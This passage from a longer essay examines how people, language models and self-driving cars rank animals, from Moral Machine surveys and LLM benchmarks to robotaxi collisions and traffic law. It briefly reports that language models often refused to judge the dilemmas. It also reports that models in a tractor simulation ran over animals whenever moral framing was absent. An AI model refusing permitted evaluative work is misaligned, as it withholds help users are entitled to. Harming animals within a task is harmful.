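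### Filling in what voters did not say

The Moral Machine data contain only about 14 decisions per voter, which is few for estimating 23 weights. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used a hierarchical Bayesian model to deal with this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. The model assumes that each person's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country, so it can use other people's answers to help estimate that person's weights. The researchers fitted the model to eight decisions from each respondent and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as they added respondents and were better than those of three simpler models.

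The model also describes each character by general features, such as "elderly" or "non-human", which would affect how it weighs an animal that the survey left out. If a car described a tarantula only as non-human, the model would give it the weight that people had given to dogs and cats, so the tarantula would benefit from being left out.

Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas in which the model predicted a nearly even split. They suggest using response times as further evidence, since a quick answer may mean the person sees a large difference in value between the options. That would be risky with spiders, because people can recoil from them quickly and the model would treat a fast, disgusted answer as a strong moral preference.

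All these models give each feature a number that an engineer can look up and question. The neural network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the same survey had more than 3,000 adjustable parameters, but none of them is the value of a dog. Given enough data, it predicted people's choices better than the first version of their model based on values and rules, which had 22 parameters. To find out how such a network ranks two animals, someone has to present it with many dilemmas and record the results.

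Even a perfect model of the voters would only describe them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) object in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that facts about people's preferences do not by themselves imply anything about what a car ought to do.

### Attitudes in ordinary text

People reveal attitudes to animals in writing even when they are not discussing ethics. Leach, Kitchin and colleagues measured these attitudes in *Speciesism in everyday language* (2022) using word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a many-dimensional space. A program first gives every word a random position. It then leaves a word out of a sentence, predicts it from the words around it, and adjusts the positions to improve the prediction. After it repeats this over a large body of text, words that people use in similar ways lie close together.

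The researchers gave each animal word a score for concern:

concern = average similarity to words like "care" and "sympathy" − average similarity to words like "apathy" and "neglect"

The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers used the same method to score value, with words like "precious" and "important" on one side and "worthless" and "useless" on the other. They pooled results from seven sets of embeddings, which covered websites, news, tweets, books, film and television scripts, and recorded conversations.

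The table shows how far words for companion animals, including "cat" and "kitten", scored above words for other animals. The unit is the standard deviation (Cohen's *d*).

| Companion animals compared with | Concern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing wild animals, such as dolphins | 0.79 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Food animals, such as pigs | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Unappealing wild animals, such as snakes | 0.70 | 0.79 |

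Everyday English therefore contains a preference for pets, which is so strong for concern that companion animals did not score reliably below humans.

But the scores for concern may reflect practical care as well as moral concern. The word list includes "care", "aid" and "help", and people write about caring for cats because cats need food and vets. Food animals also scored 0.36 standard deviations higher for concern than appealing wild animals, which supports this suspicion. Few people would say a chicken deserves more sympathy than a dolphin, but farmers do look after chickens.

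A person can tell the difference between "people feed cats" and "cats matter more". A program that learns only which words occur in similar contexts has much less information to distinguish them, so it could treat a fact about who looks after an animal as a ranking of how much the animal matters.

Word embeddings show that the kind of text language models learn from contains a preference for pets. But embeddings don't make choices, so researchers have to test whether a language model's choices fit this preference.

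### Language models on the Moral Machine

In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology published a test of language models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The models differed from one another and from the human respondents. In a larger test in 2025, bigger models tended to come closer to human preferences, but the test covered few models.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 versions of models. Most judged 10,000 written dilemmas, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. For each model, Takemoto calculated the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of all nine factors in the survey. The distance between a model and the human respondents is then

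*D* = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's AMCE − humans' AMCE)²)

This distance shrank slowly as models grew. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 per cent closer to the human respondents. Models that reason at length were also closer, especially small ones.

The distance is a weak measure of how a model ranks animals, because species is only one of the nine factors. It can also be large for a model that always saves humans. Human respondents had an AMCE of 0.58 for species, while such a model would have an AMCE of 1. Even if it matched people on the other eight factors, its distance would be 0.42. To reach a distance of zero, it would have to let humans die for pets about one time in five. A model may therefore seem imperfectly aligned with people just because it chooses consistently, as one person might, while the human figure averages many people's choices.

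The results also depend on whether the models answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found in its first tests that models often refused to judge these dilemmas.

When models do answer, adding one sentence to the prompt can change the result. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as one of 14 personas, drawn from seven opposing pairs. The personas included someone with a PhD, someone very religious and someone who earns less than $10,000 a year. Political personas had the largest effect overall. In choices between species, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to shift towards sparing pets, whichever persona they were given.

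The extra sentence may have made the models less consistent. A model that answered at random would have an AMCE of zero, so adding randomness to a strong preference for humans will look like a new sympathy for pets. A learned stereotype about who loves animals is a less simple explanation, and an unlikely one if opposite personas, such as rich and poor, push the answers the same way.

### What models write about animals

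Other tests cover many more kinds of animal. In *What do large language models say about animals?*, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) asked models both Reddit and synthetic questions to study the risk that the answers would encourage harm to animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) looked at whether models treat species differently.

Researchers wrote a benchmark of 1,003 remarks with the help of a language model. In a typical remark, the speaker loves a new jacket made of pig leather. The remarks mention 44 species but leave out cats and dogs. The researchers asked 17 models whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86 per cent of the remarks as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong.

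How often the models condemned the remarks varied by species, from 27 per cent for sheep to 69 per cent for rabbits. They also condemned the use of animals for fur (49 per cent) more often than hunting (38 per cent), leather (30 per cent) or meat (28 per cent).

Cuteness may not explain why rabbits scored higher than lambs, which are also cute. The remarks about the two species may have concerned different uses. If more of the rabbit remarks were about fur, the models' negative responses to fur would raise the rabbits' score regardless of how rabbits look.

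In a separate experiment, the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, a cow or a chicken, the models went along with the sentence 59 per cent of the time on average. When it was a cat, a dog or a dolphin, they objected or refused 95 per cent of the time. They offered justifications for the violence in 19.4 per cent of the texts about farmed animals and 0.6 per cent of the texts about the other animals. The models thus distinguished between pets and food much as people in Western countries do.

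Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models some tests that psychologists had used on people. On a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, the models scored as less speciesist than the average American. But in the dilemma with two sinking boats, they favoured humans more strongly than adult participants had, nearly always saving one human even over 100 dogs or pigs.

Another set of dilemmas may explain this. When the researchers described a human and a chimpanzee as equally intelligent, none of the seven models favoured either one, while people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five models favoured saving it. Most models also strongly favoured a clever chimpanzee over a less clever one. The researchers tentatively suggest that models favour humans more for their mental abilities than for their species.

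If so, a model might save a kitten from a tarantula because text describes cats as having richer minds. But the dilemmas about chimpanzees drew attention to intelligence and gave the models little other information. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that models might give as much weight to an irrelevant trait if a question emphasised it.

### Nine language models drive tractors

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would give something up to avoid killing an animal, which they don't have to do when answering a questionnaire. Nine language models played a farming game in which each controlled two tractors and had to harvest corn. Each farm had 18 animals, half farmed (such as pigs, geese and a cow) and half wild (such as boars, wild geese and an opossum).

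An autopilot steered the tractors and stopped when something blocked the way. The model then chose whether to drive over the obstacle, swerve round it or leave the pasture. Swerving usually used two units of fuel, and leaving used more. Driving over an animal or a hay bale carried no penalty, but hitting a rock used ten units and damaged the tractor. Each tractor started with over 200 units in the researchers' example, and no crew ever ran out. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier decisions, made each choice.

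The instructions did not say how to treat animals. One version told the model that its team would be scored on crops, teamwork and "your morality", without defining morality. Another version left morality out. Each model played 30 games with each version.

| Model | Animals run over, with the moral instruction | Animals run over, without it | Hay bales run over, with the moral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
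| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

The percentages are shares of encounters. Models that swerved more often had many more encounters, because they could meet a surviving animal again. Counting each animal once changes no figure by more than 5.5 percentage points. Without the moral instruction, Sonnet 5 ran over 99 per cent of the animals, but it did almost no reasoning before answering in those games.

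None of the models hit more than about one per cent of the rocks, so they could use the controls and avoid things when there was a reason to. A model could also spare animals and still harvest well. GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals in 712 encounters and brought in more of its own corn than any other model.

When a detour used eight units of fuel instead of one, Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17 to 38.7 per cent, while Terra still spared about 95 per cent of the animals. Some models ran over animals even when the route around them was no longer than the route through them, so saving fuel cannot fully explain this behaviour.

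### What the moral instruction changed

Removing the moral instruction raised the kill rate by 61 to nearly 100 percentage points in the six models in the table that reasoned before answering and have comparable figures. In its written reasoning, Haiku described a pig as "a living creature" that a moral agent would avoid harming when it had the instruction, but called the pig "just an obstacle" in the same situation without it.

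The instruction had little or no effect on the two models that cannot reason before they answer. Turning reasoning off in Haiku raised its kill rate from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent, even with the instruction in place. But more reasoning did not always lower the kill rate. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reasoned at great length, and Gemini killed 16 times as often as DeepSeek.

Concern for animals alone does not explain the instruction's effect, since Sol spared 99 per cent of the hay bales with it and flattened 99 per cent without it. The models took about as much of the neighbour's corn either way, so the instruction did not make them moral in every respect. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the game presents the two choices. It pauses for a decision about each animal but has no prompt about whether stealing is all right.

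The effect also largely depended on four points about driving in the instructions, one of which was that the tractor flattens most things without penalty. When the researchers removed all four, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 18 to about 3 per cent and Gemini's from 39 to about 4. Gemini's rate stayed low when they replaced the points with a passage of the same length about the weather and other trivia, so the length of the prompt did not explain its higher rate. Ordinary operating instructions seem to have made the models answer more like a machine's operator and less like a moral agent.

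These results show that the same model can spare nearly all the animals or kill nearly all of them, depending on a few lines of text, so it is hard to say how much any of these models "values" a pig. A model's ranking of the animals may be more stable than the rate at which it kills them.

### Wild animals and farmed ones

When given the moral instruction, all nine models ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no real tendency either way, all nine would lean in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. The models are not fully independent, since they learned from similar text and some come from the same company, but the tendency they share is still real.

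Boars and pigs are the closest comparison, because domestic pigs descend from wild boar and presumably feel pain in much the same way. Every model ran over boars more often than pigs. All three of Terra's victims were boars, and 16 of Haiku's 25 were boars or wild geese.

Brazilek and colleagues think that models spare farm animals partly because the animals are worth money to the farmer. The game does put the model on "your family's farm", though the model is never told who owns the animals. The researchers also consider whether models treat mice and opossums as pests. Boars have a reputation for being dangerous, and people give less moral standing to animals they think of as harmful. The models did not explain the difference in their messages to their crews, so the messages don't confirm any of these explanations.

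This result differs from that of the experiment in which models readily continued sentences about killing pigs but refused when the victim was a cat, a dog or a dolphin. Models favored the non-farmed animals in that experiment and the farmed animals in the tractor study. The difference may come from the choice of non-farmed animals, which were two pets and a popular wild animal in the first study and boars, mice and opossums in the second. A model that ranked pets first, farm animals second and most wild animals last could produce both results.

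The word statistics suggest a similar order. Companion animals scored highest for concern, followed by food animals and then both groups of wild animals, although the gap between food animals and unappealing wild ones was not statistically reliable. In each case, an animal seems to rank higher the more people own it, feed it or live with it. This is only a plausible way to fit the three studies together, because they used different systems, and refusing to write about eating a dog is a different act from using fuel to avoid a goose.

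Models' stated attitudes toward an animal can be a poor guide to how they treat it. In the benchmark of remarks, models condemned the treatment of rabbits more often than that of any other animal. On the farm, where rabbits counted as wild, they were five of GPT-5 mini's 25 victims.

### Cute animals and ugly ones

HarvestBench included no pets and did not isolate attractiveness. Its groups did not follow attractiveness either, since the wild animals included rabbits and squirrels and the farmed ones included cows and pigs. The models read that "a pig" or "a boar" was ahead but saw no images, so an animal's looks could affect the choice only through what people have written about it.

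Leach, Kitchin and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. Their appealing wild animals were dolphins, chimpanzees, bears and kangaroos, and the unappealing ones included snakes, snails, frogs and bats. The two groups did not differ reliably on concern (*d* = −0.14). The appealing animals scored higher on value (*d* = 0.41), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.76, so the true difference could be very small. All four appealing animals are also large mammals, and two are famous for their intelligence. These traits may contribute as much as beauty to the value people express in writing.

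A better test would change one trait at a time, as psychologists have done in experiments with invented animals. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar creature as cute or ugly, and as sensitive to pain or not, and then ask a model to use fuel to avoid it. Jotautaitė and colleagues list cuteness among the traits that future studies should vary independently.

Asking a language model to choose between a kitten and a tarantula would reveal much less. The model would probably save the kitten whether it had only absorbed people's affection for pets or had weighed the scientific evidence about what each animal can feel.

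## How self-driving cars and traffic law treat animals

The language models that drove tractors were told in text that a pig was ahead. A self-driving car has to detect from camera and lidar data that something is on the road before it can treat a kitten differently from a tarantula. The collisions described below, none of which involved a choice between two animals, mostly show how hard it is to detect a small animal in time and how little the rules require of a car that does.

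### From the sensors to the brakes

The software in a self-driving car typically works in four steps:

1. It detects objects by grouping pixels from the cameras, radio echoes from the radar and, in many cars, laser echoes from the lidar.
2. It gives each object a label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", with a probability.
3. It predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds.
4. It compares possible paths, including braking, swerving and carrying on, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

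Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several steps at once, but the car still has to solve the same problems. In simplified form, the comparison in the last step is

cost of a path = sum over all objects of (probability of hitting the object × harm of hitting it) + cost of hard braking, leaving the lane and so on

The harm term could make a car favor kittens over tarantulas, but only if engineers weighted harm to a kitten more heavily and the car could tell the two animals apart. Robotaxi companies do not publish these weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a dog counts for more than a cardboard box of the same size.

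An animal can die when any step fails, and sometimes when none does. After a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023, the company said that the system had correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact" (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*). Volvo found that its system for detecting large animals misjudged the distance to kangaroos, because it measured distance from where an animal touched the ground, and a kangaroo in mid-hop looks further away than it is.

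Braking has its own risks. In May 2025 a cat crossed in front of a Waymo in Paradise Valley, Arizona, and the car collided with the cat and then with an SUV, according to a company report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The recorded speed of 0 mph suggests the Waymo had stopped. A self-driving car that brakes hard for every small animal will sometimes spare the animal but cause a crash that injures a driver.

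### Which animals have a label

Engineers train detection software on images and laser scans in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. The main public datasets say little about animals:

| Dataset | Labels that cover animals |
|---|---|
| KITTI | None |
| Cityscapes | "Dynamic", a leftover label that also covers bags and movable bins |
| nuScenes | "Animal" |
| Argoverse 2 | "Dog" and "animal" |
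| Waymo Open Dataset, 3D boxes | None |

In the nuScenes dataset, fewer than 1,000 of roughly 1.2 million labeled boxes contain an animal, and its standard detection contest does not count them. A planner that received only the label "animal" would have to treat a kitten and a tarantula alike, much as the cluster model did in the driving simulator.

Leaving an animal unlabeled in training images can put it at greater risk than giving it a vague label. If the images include an unlabeled cat, the software is penalized for detecting it, so it learns to treat cats as part of the background. Developers therefore often add a second detector that looks for anything sticking up from the road. This protects unfamiliar animals, but only if they are big enough for it to detect.

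Computers can tell a kitten from a tarantula. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has had a tarantula category for over a decade. But its photographers usually stood close to the spider and pointed the camera at it. Companies also train on private data, so public datasets don't show what a commercial robotaxi can recognise.

### A kitten and a tarantula at 30 metres

Suppose a car has a lidar whose laser beams are 0.1 degrees apart, both across and up and down. At a distance *d*, neighbouring points are then

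spacing = *d* × tan(0.1°)

apart, which at 30 metres is about 5.2 cm. A tarantula 15 cm across is about three points wide. One the size of a dinner plate would be about five points wide, but its legs are so thin that some beams would pass between them.

Height matters as much as width. Treat the tarantula as a rectangle 15 cm wide and 5 cm high, and a kitten seen from the side as one 25 cm wide and 15 cm high. The number of points on each is its area divided by the square of the spacing. Suppose also that the software ignores any cluster of fewer than 12 points, that the car takes half a second to react, and that it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it needs

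13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 21 metres

to stop.

| | Kitten | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|
| Points at 30 metres | about 14 | about 3 |
| Distance at which it reaches 12 points | 32 metres | 14 metres |
| Result at 50 km/h | The car stops 11 metres short | The car hits it at about 34 km/h |

The car saves the kitten and runs over the tarantula, although nobody has programmed it to prefer either. The result is similar if its brakes have failed and the animals are in different lanes. The car detects the kitten first, and for more than a second afterwards it detects nothing in the tarantula's lane. It may already have swerved into that lane by the time it detects the spider.

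The threshold of 12 points is an assumption, and changing it changes which animals survive. With a threshold of four, the car would detect the tarantula at about 25 metres and stop. But it would also brake for more leaves, litter and spray, and each unnecessary stop risks a rear-end collision. An engineer who raises the threshold to prevent false alarms makes the car more dangerous to spiders, probably without having thought about them. At 30 km/h, the car could stop for the tarantula even with a threshold of 12, because it would need only about nine metres.

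### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

A camera can see finer detail than this lidar. In an image 3,840 pixels wide that covers 120 degrees, each pixel spans about 1.6 cm at 30 metres, so the tarantula is nine pixels wide and the kitten 15. The camera can pick out an animal only if its pixels differ from those around them. On a road that reflects 10 per cent of the light falling on it, a white cat reflecting 60 per cent is six times as bright as the road, while a grey kitten reflecting 12 per cent is only a fifth brighter. At night, random noise in the image can hide a difference that small. A brown tarantula would be about as hard to distinguish from the road as the grey kitten.

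In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, did not run all night mainly because the company was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, reports that Tesla had just moved closing time from 10 pm to 11 pm, although the service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's latest model has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars runs around the clock.

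Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark, though dark fur reflects less of that light than pale fur. Musk has long dismissed lidar. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter quotes his reply that cameras "can see very well in the dark" if the software counts photons. Potter points out that this describes what the software might achieve, not how the Austin cars were running.

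Taken at face value, Musk's statement means that Tesla gave up fares to avoid killing pets, which would be an unusually costly way to protect animals. Tesla may also have been concerned about people, since software that can't distinguish a kitten from the road may also have trouble with a person in dark clothes. Potter reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, was already investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility.

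### The cat, the dog and the duck

KitKat was a cat who lived in Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. A Waymo ran over him on 27 October 2025. Neighbours built a memorial outside the shop, and Jackie Fielder, who represents the area on the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on whether to allow driverless cars, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025).

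Waymo told Gizmodo that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", and sent its sympathies to the owner and the community. Surveillance footage that The New York Times published in December made the death look less sudden. *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026) describes a bystander crouching near the front of the car to coax KitKat away from a tyre, and the cat moving further underneath before the car drove off. A human driver might not have seen the cat either, but would probably have wondered why someone was crouching beside the wheel.

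The political response was mostly about who should control driverless cars, an old dispute. In 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors had already backed a state bill that would have barred driverless services from any area until its local government authorised them. Industry experts told Mission Local (2025) that separate rules for each county would be unwieldy, though they agreed that Waymo had to do better. In *A driverless vehicle killed a San Francisco cat*, the No Kill Advocacy Center doubted that the state would give up its power. It proposed a law requiring driverless cars to brake for cats and other small animals. At 50 km/h, a car with the lidar in the example above could comply with such a law for a kitten, but not for a tarantula.

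On 30 November 2025 another Waymo hit a small dog in San Francisco, and the dog's family later had it put down. Children in the car saw the collision, according to a passenger's account on Reddit. In a statement that Slashdot reproduced, Waymo described the dog as "unleashed" and said its cars have far fewer collisions that cause injuries than human drivers do. That comparison covers injuries to people, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safer for dogs.

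In Austin, a car that the company Avride was testing killed a duck that had wandered from her eggs near a park lake. One resident said that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and had just run a stop sign. Landymore (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, reports that Avride checked the vehicle's data and denied that it had run the stop sign. The company promised an investigation and temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake. According to the resident, a person was in the driver's seat, so a human may have failed to react too. Avride's denial about the stop sign doesn't settle whether the software missed the duck or detected her too late.

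### The animals nobody protested about

Other animals appear in the crash reports that companies have to send to NHTSA, which the website Platform Aeronaut republishes. In January 2026, a raccoon ran in front of a Waymo near Austin at 3 a.m. The car slowed from 49 mph but still hit it. Waymo reported the damage to the car, which had to be towed, but not what happened to the raccoon. In another report, a test driver took control shortly before the car hit a raccoon.

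Some cats, like the raccoons, attracted little attention. Platform Aeronaut reports that a Waymo hit an animal that "appeared to be a cat" in Phoenix in June 2024, and that another killed a domestic animal in Tempe in January 2025 after it emerged from a gap in a queue of traffic. Neither incident seems to have caused nearly as much outcry as KitKat's death. KitKat had a name, an owner and a street full of people who knew him. The duck had no owner, but one visitor to the park described her as wildlife "that we all know and love". The public reaction in these cases fits how familiar the animal was better than it fits the animal's species, though San Francisco's existing quarrel with robotaxis must also have helped to make KitKat famous.

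Researchers have also paid more attention to some animals than to others. In *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers on animals and machines such as self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots. Only nine directly studied encounters between animals and these machines. Domestic animals accounted for 19 of the 33 mentions of identifiable kinds of animal, and small or unusual species for three, all hedgehogs. In YouTube videos and Reddit discussions, they counted 31 mentions of domestic animals, six of alligators, crocodiles or sharks, and none of small or unusual species.

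These counts reflect what people film and write about, not how often self-driving cars hit each kind of animal. A passenger is unlikely to notice or film a spider under the wheels. The search also favoured familiar animals, because the researchers used words such as "deer", "cat" and "dog" to find the videos and discussions.

### What a crash report counts

The American reporting rules make collisions with small animals even harder to find. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property that causes injury, death or property damage. It also defines a "vulnerable road user" as a person, so a company must report any collision with a pedestrian but not every collision with a dog. Whether a company must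 report a collision with an animal usually depends on whether property was damaged or the car had to be towed.

A case from Los Angeles in May 2026 shows the effect. A domestic animal ran into the road, and a Waymo slowed but hit it. According to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the animal "sustained injuries", but the field for injuries reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported". The account mentions no damage to the car, so "Property Damage" apparently refers to the animal.

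On that reading, injuring a pet can trigger a report because somebody owns it, and hitting a raccoon can trigger one if it damages the car. A robotaxi could repeatedly run over wild tarantulas without any of the collisions appearing in the federal data, because the animals have no owner and don't damage the car. An escaped pet tarantula would in principle count as property, but someone would have to notice that it had been hit.

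Musk drew on the same data when he attacked Waymo in October 2026, calling its cars "pet destroyers" and saying that Tesla had an update to help its own cars detect animals at night. Price (2026) covered the dispute for Fox Business in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*. According to *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’*, Waymo had reported at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them with domestic animals, while Tesla had reported one. Musk gave no figures for how well the update worked.

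Nine against one is almost no evidence of which company's cars are safer for pets, because Waymo had thousands of driverless cars on the road day and night, while Popa puts Tesla's driverless fleet in Austin at about 17 in August. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that the agency does not adjust the numbers for distance driven. Musk had also taken the other side a year earlier, after KitKat's death, when he shared a post from an account that had defended driverless cars as saviours of neighbourhood pets, Gizmodo reported.

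### Animals in safety standards and traffic law

Engineers who design a car's electronics commonly follow ISO 26262, an international safety standard that defines harm as injury to people. A fault that would make a car run over a cat without endangering people therefore falls into the lowest severity class. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, requires tests with other vehicles and pedestrian dummies, but none with animals.

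Large animals get some protection because hitting one can kill the people in the car. Volvo designed its system to detect moose and deer, not kittens. A two-tonne car that hits a 4 kg cat at 50 km/h slows by only about 0.1 km/h, and its passengers may feel nothing. Safety engineering therefore ranks animals by weight, which puts a wild boar far above a kitten. Most people would rank the kitten above the boar, though they would also rank a tarantula low.

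Germany has the clearest official guidance on choices between animals and people. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The seventh gives human life priority over other interests and requires programmers to accept harm to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. The ninth forbids distinguishing between potential human victims by age, sex or other personal features. The rules don't cover choices between two animals, so they would allow a car to favour kittens over spiders.

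In 2021 Germany wrote much of this into its road traffic law. When a fully driverless vehicle can't avoid all harm, it must weigh the interests at stake and put human life first. The law does not rank animals against property or against one another. Under the German civil code, animals are not things, but the rules for things apply to them unless another law provides otherwise.

Ordinary German traffic rules affect small animals more often. A driver may not brake hard without a compelling reason when someone is following, and courts have often held that a small animal is not a compelling reason. A driver who brakes hard for a kitten may have to pay part of the damage if the car behind hits them. Braking for a boar is easier to justify because hitting one is more dangerous.

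Under section 170 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver must stop after an accident that injures a horse, cattle, an ass, a mule, a sheep, a pig, a goat or a dog, and must report it to the police if they don't give their details to someone entitled to ask for them. Cats are not on the list. Campaigners have tried to add them, but when MPs debated the question in January 2023, the government said it had no plans to do so because the list is based on animals' status as working animals, not as pets. New York's equivalent law covers horses, dogs, cats and cattle. Both laws set out what a driver must do after hitting an animal, not which animal to hit.

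Laws against cruelty treat kittens and tarantulas differently. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, covers only vertebrates, so it excludes spiders. Its ban on causing unnecessary suffering protects even a stray kitten, because cats are commonly domesticated in Britain. In Germany it is a crime to kill a vertebrate without good reason. A driver who deliberately ran over a kitten would risk prosecution under either law. Doing the same to a tarantula would not break these laws, though laws protecting wildlife or other people's property might apply.

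### A machine that makes an exception for spiders

The most explicit attempt to write distinctions between species into a machine concerns a vacuum cleaner. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, describes a robot that is meant to clean floors without killing ladybirds. Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics in Switzerland, designed it as a decision tree, a series of questions that lead to an action:

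1. Is there something in the robot's path?
2. If so, is it an animal?
3. If it is an animal, how big is it? A cat is too large for the robot to suck up, but a ladybird is not.
4. If the animal is small enough to be at risk and belongs to a protected kind, the robot stops.

To recognise a ladybird, the robot would look for a red or yellowish colour, then look for spots, then compare the whole image with known species. Bendel recommends combining the three checks because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

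Each branch of the tree has numbered notes giving the moral, commercial or technical reasons for it, which buyers could read in the manual. Someone who disagrees with the treatment of beetles can find the relevant branch and the reason for it, so the ranking is much easier to challenge than one hidden among a neural network's parameters.

Bendel gives several reasons for sparing ladybirds: they eat pests, they move too slowly to escape, many people like them, and some countries regard them as lucky. Because some owners use their vacuum cleaners specifically to get rid of spiders, woodlice and flies, LADYBIRD would make an exception and not spare these animals. Bendel admits that this contradicts the aim of an animal-friendly machine. Spiders also eat pests, so usefulness can't explain why LADYBIRD would spare ladybirds but not spiders.

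Bendel defends this flexibility by arguing that a household robot only has to reflect its owner's morality. It does what the owner would have done, and people who disagree can buy a different model. That argument is harder to apply to a car on a public road, where the animals may belong to other people and other drivers bear some of the risk.

Bendel suggests that cars slow down for hedgehogs and toads when traffic allows. He reports that developers have already designed driver assistance systems to recognise boars, deer and hedgehogs and to brake or steer around them. A car that slows down for any animal on a quiet road doesn't need to rank animals, but it still has to detect them, even those as small as a toad.

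## Whether a machine should copy, correct or ignore the preferences

When a car can't stop in time, somebody has to have decided whose ranking of animals, if anyone's, the software follows. Engineers and governments have at least five policies to choose from:

1. Copy the public's ranking of animals.
2. Keep only the preferences that survive informed reflection.
3. Weight animals by the evidence about what they can feel and lose.
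4. Treat all animals alike and attend only to human safety.
5. Let each car's owner choose.

Four cases help distinguish these policies. In the first three, the car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two animals. The first pair is a stray kitten and a common wild tarantula. The second is a stray cat and a pet cat of the same age and health. The third is an ordinary cat and a Gooty sapphire, a critically endangered blue tarantula. In the fourth case, a kitten will certainly die unless the car swerves, but swerving gives the passenger a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, roughly the risk Americans accept when they drive a hundred miles.

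### Copying the public's ranking

Self-driving cars use public roads, so the public has a claim to decide how they behave. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, reject simply copying public preferences but accept part of the case for it. They argue that in a democracy, a policy's agreement with public preferences is one reason to adopt it, and that an intuition gains some support when people in many cultures share it, provided nobody has traced it to a bias.

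Sütfeld and colleagues think moral intuitions depend so much on context that a car should match the decisions people make in the same situation. They suggest the public might well accept a car that favours pets over game or birds. A company would probably soon lose its customers if its cars ran over kittens to save spiders.

In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the Moral Machine team write that nobody should translate the survey's results directly into policy or give them to engineers as code. They say experts don't have to follow the public's preferences, though they might use them to break a tie or to prepare for the reaction to an unpopular decision. But three members of the team also helped design the voting system that turns the survey's answers into a car's decisions, as LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral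 Dilemmas for Moral Machines*.

In *The Immoral Machine*, the bioethicist John Harris considered it "outrageous in the extreme" that a sample of individual preferences might settle who lives and who dies, as Savulescu and colleagues report. Harris was writing about people, and a vote on which people to save can let a majority sacrifice a minority. In a vote about animals, the potential victims have no vote. A defender of copying people's preferences can answer that babies can't vote either, yet they do well in democracies because voters care about them. That answer works for kittens, but very few voters care about tarantulas.

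### From what people prefer to what a car ought to do

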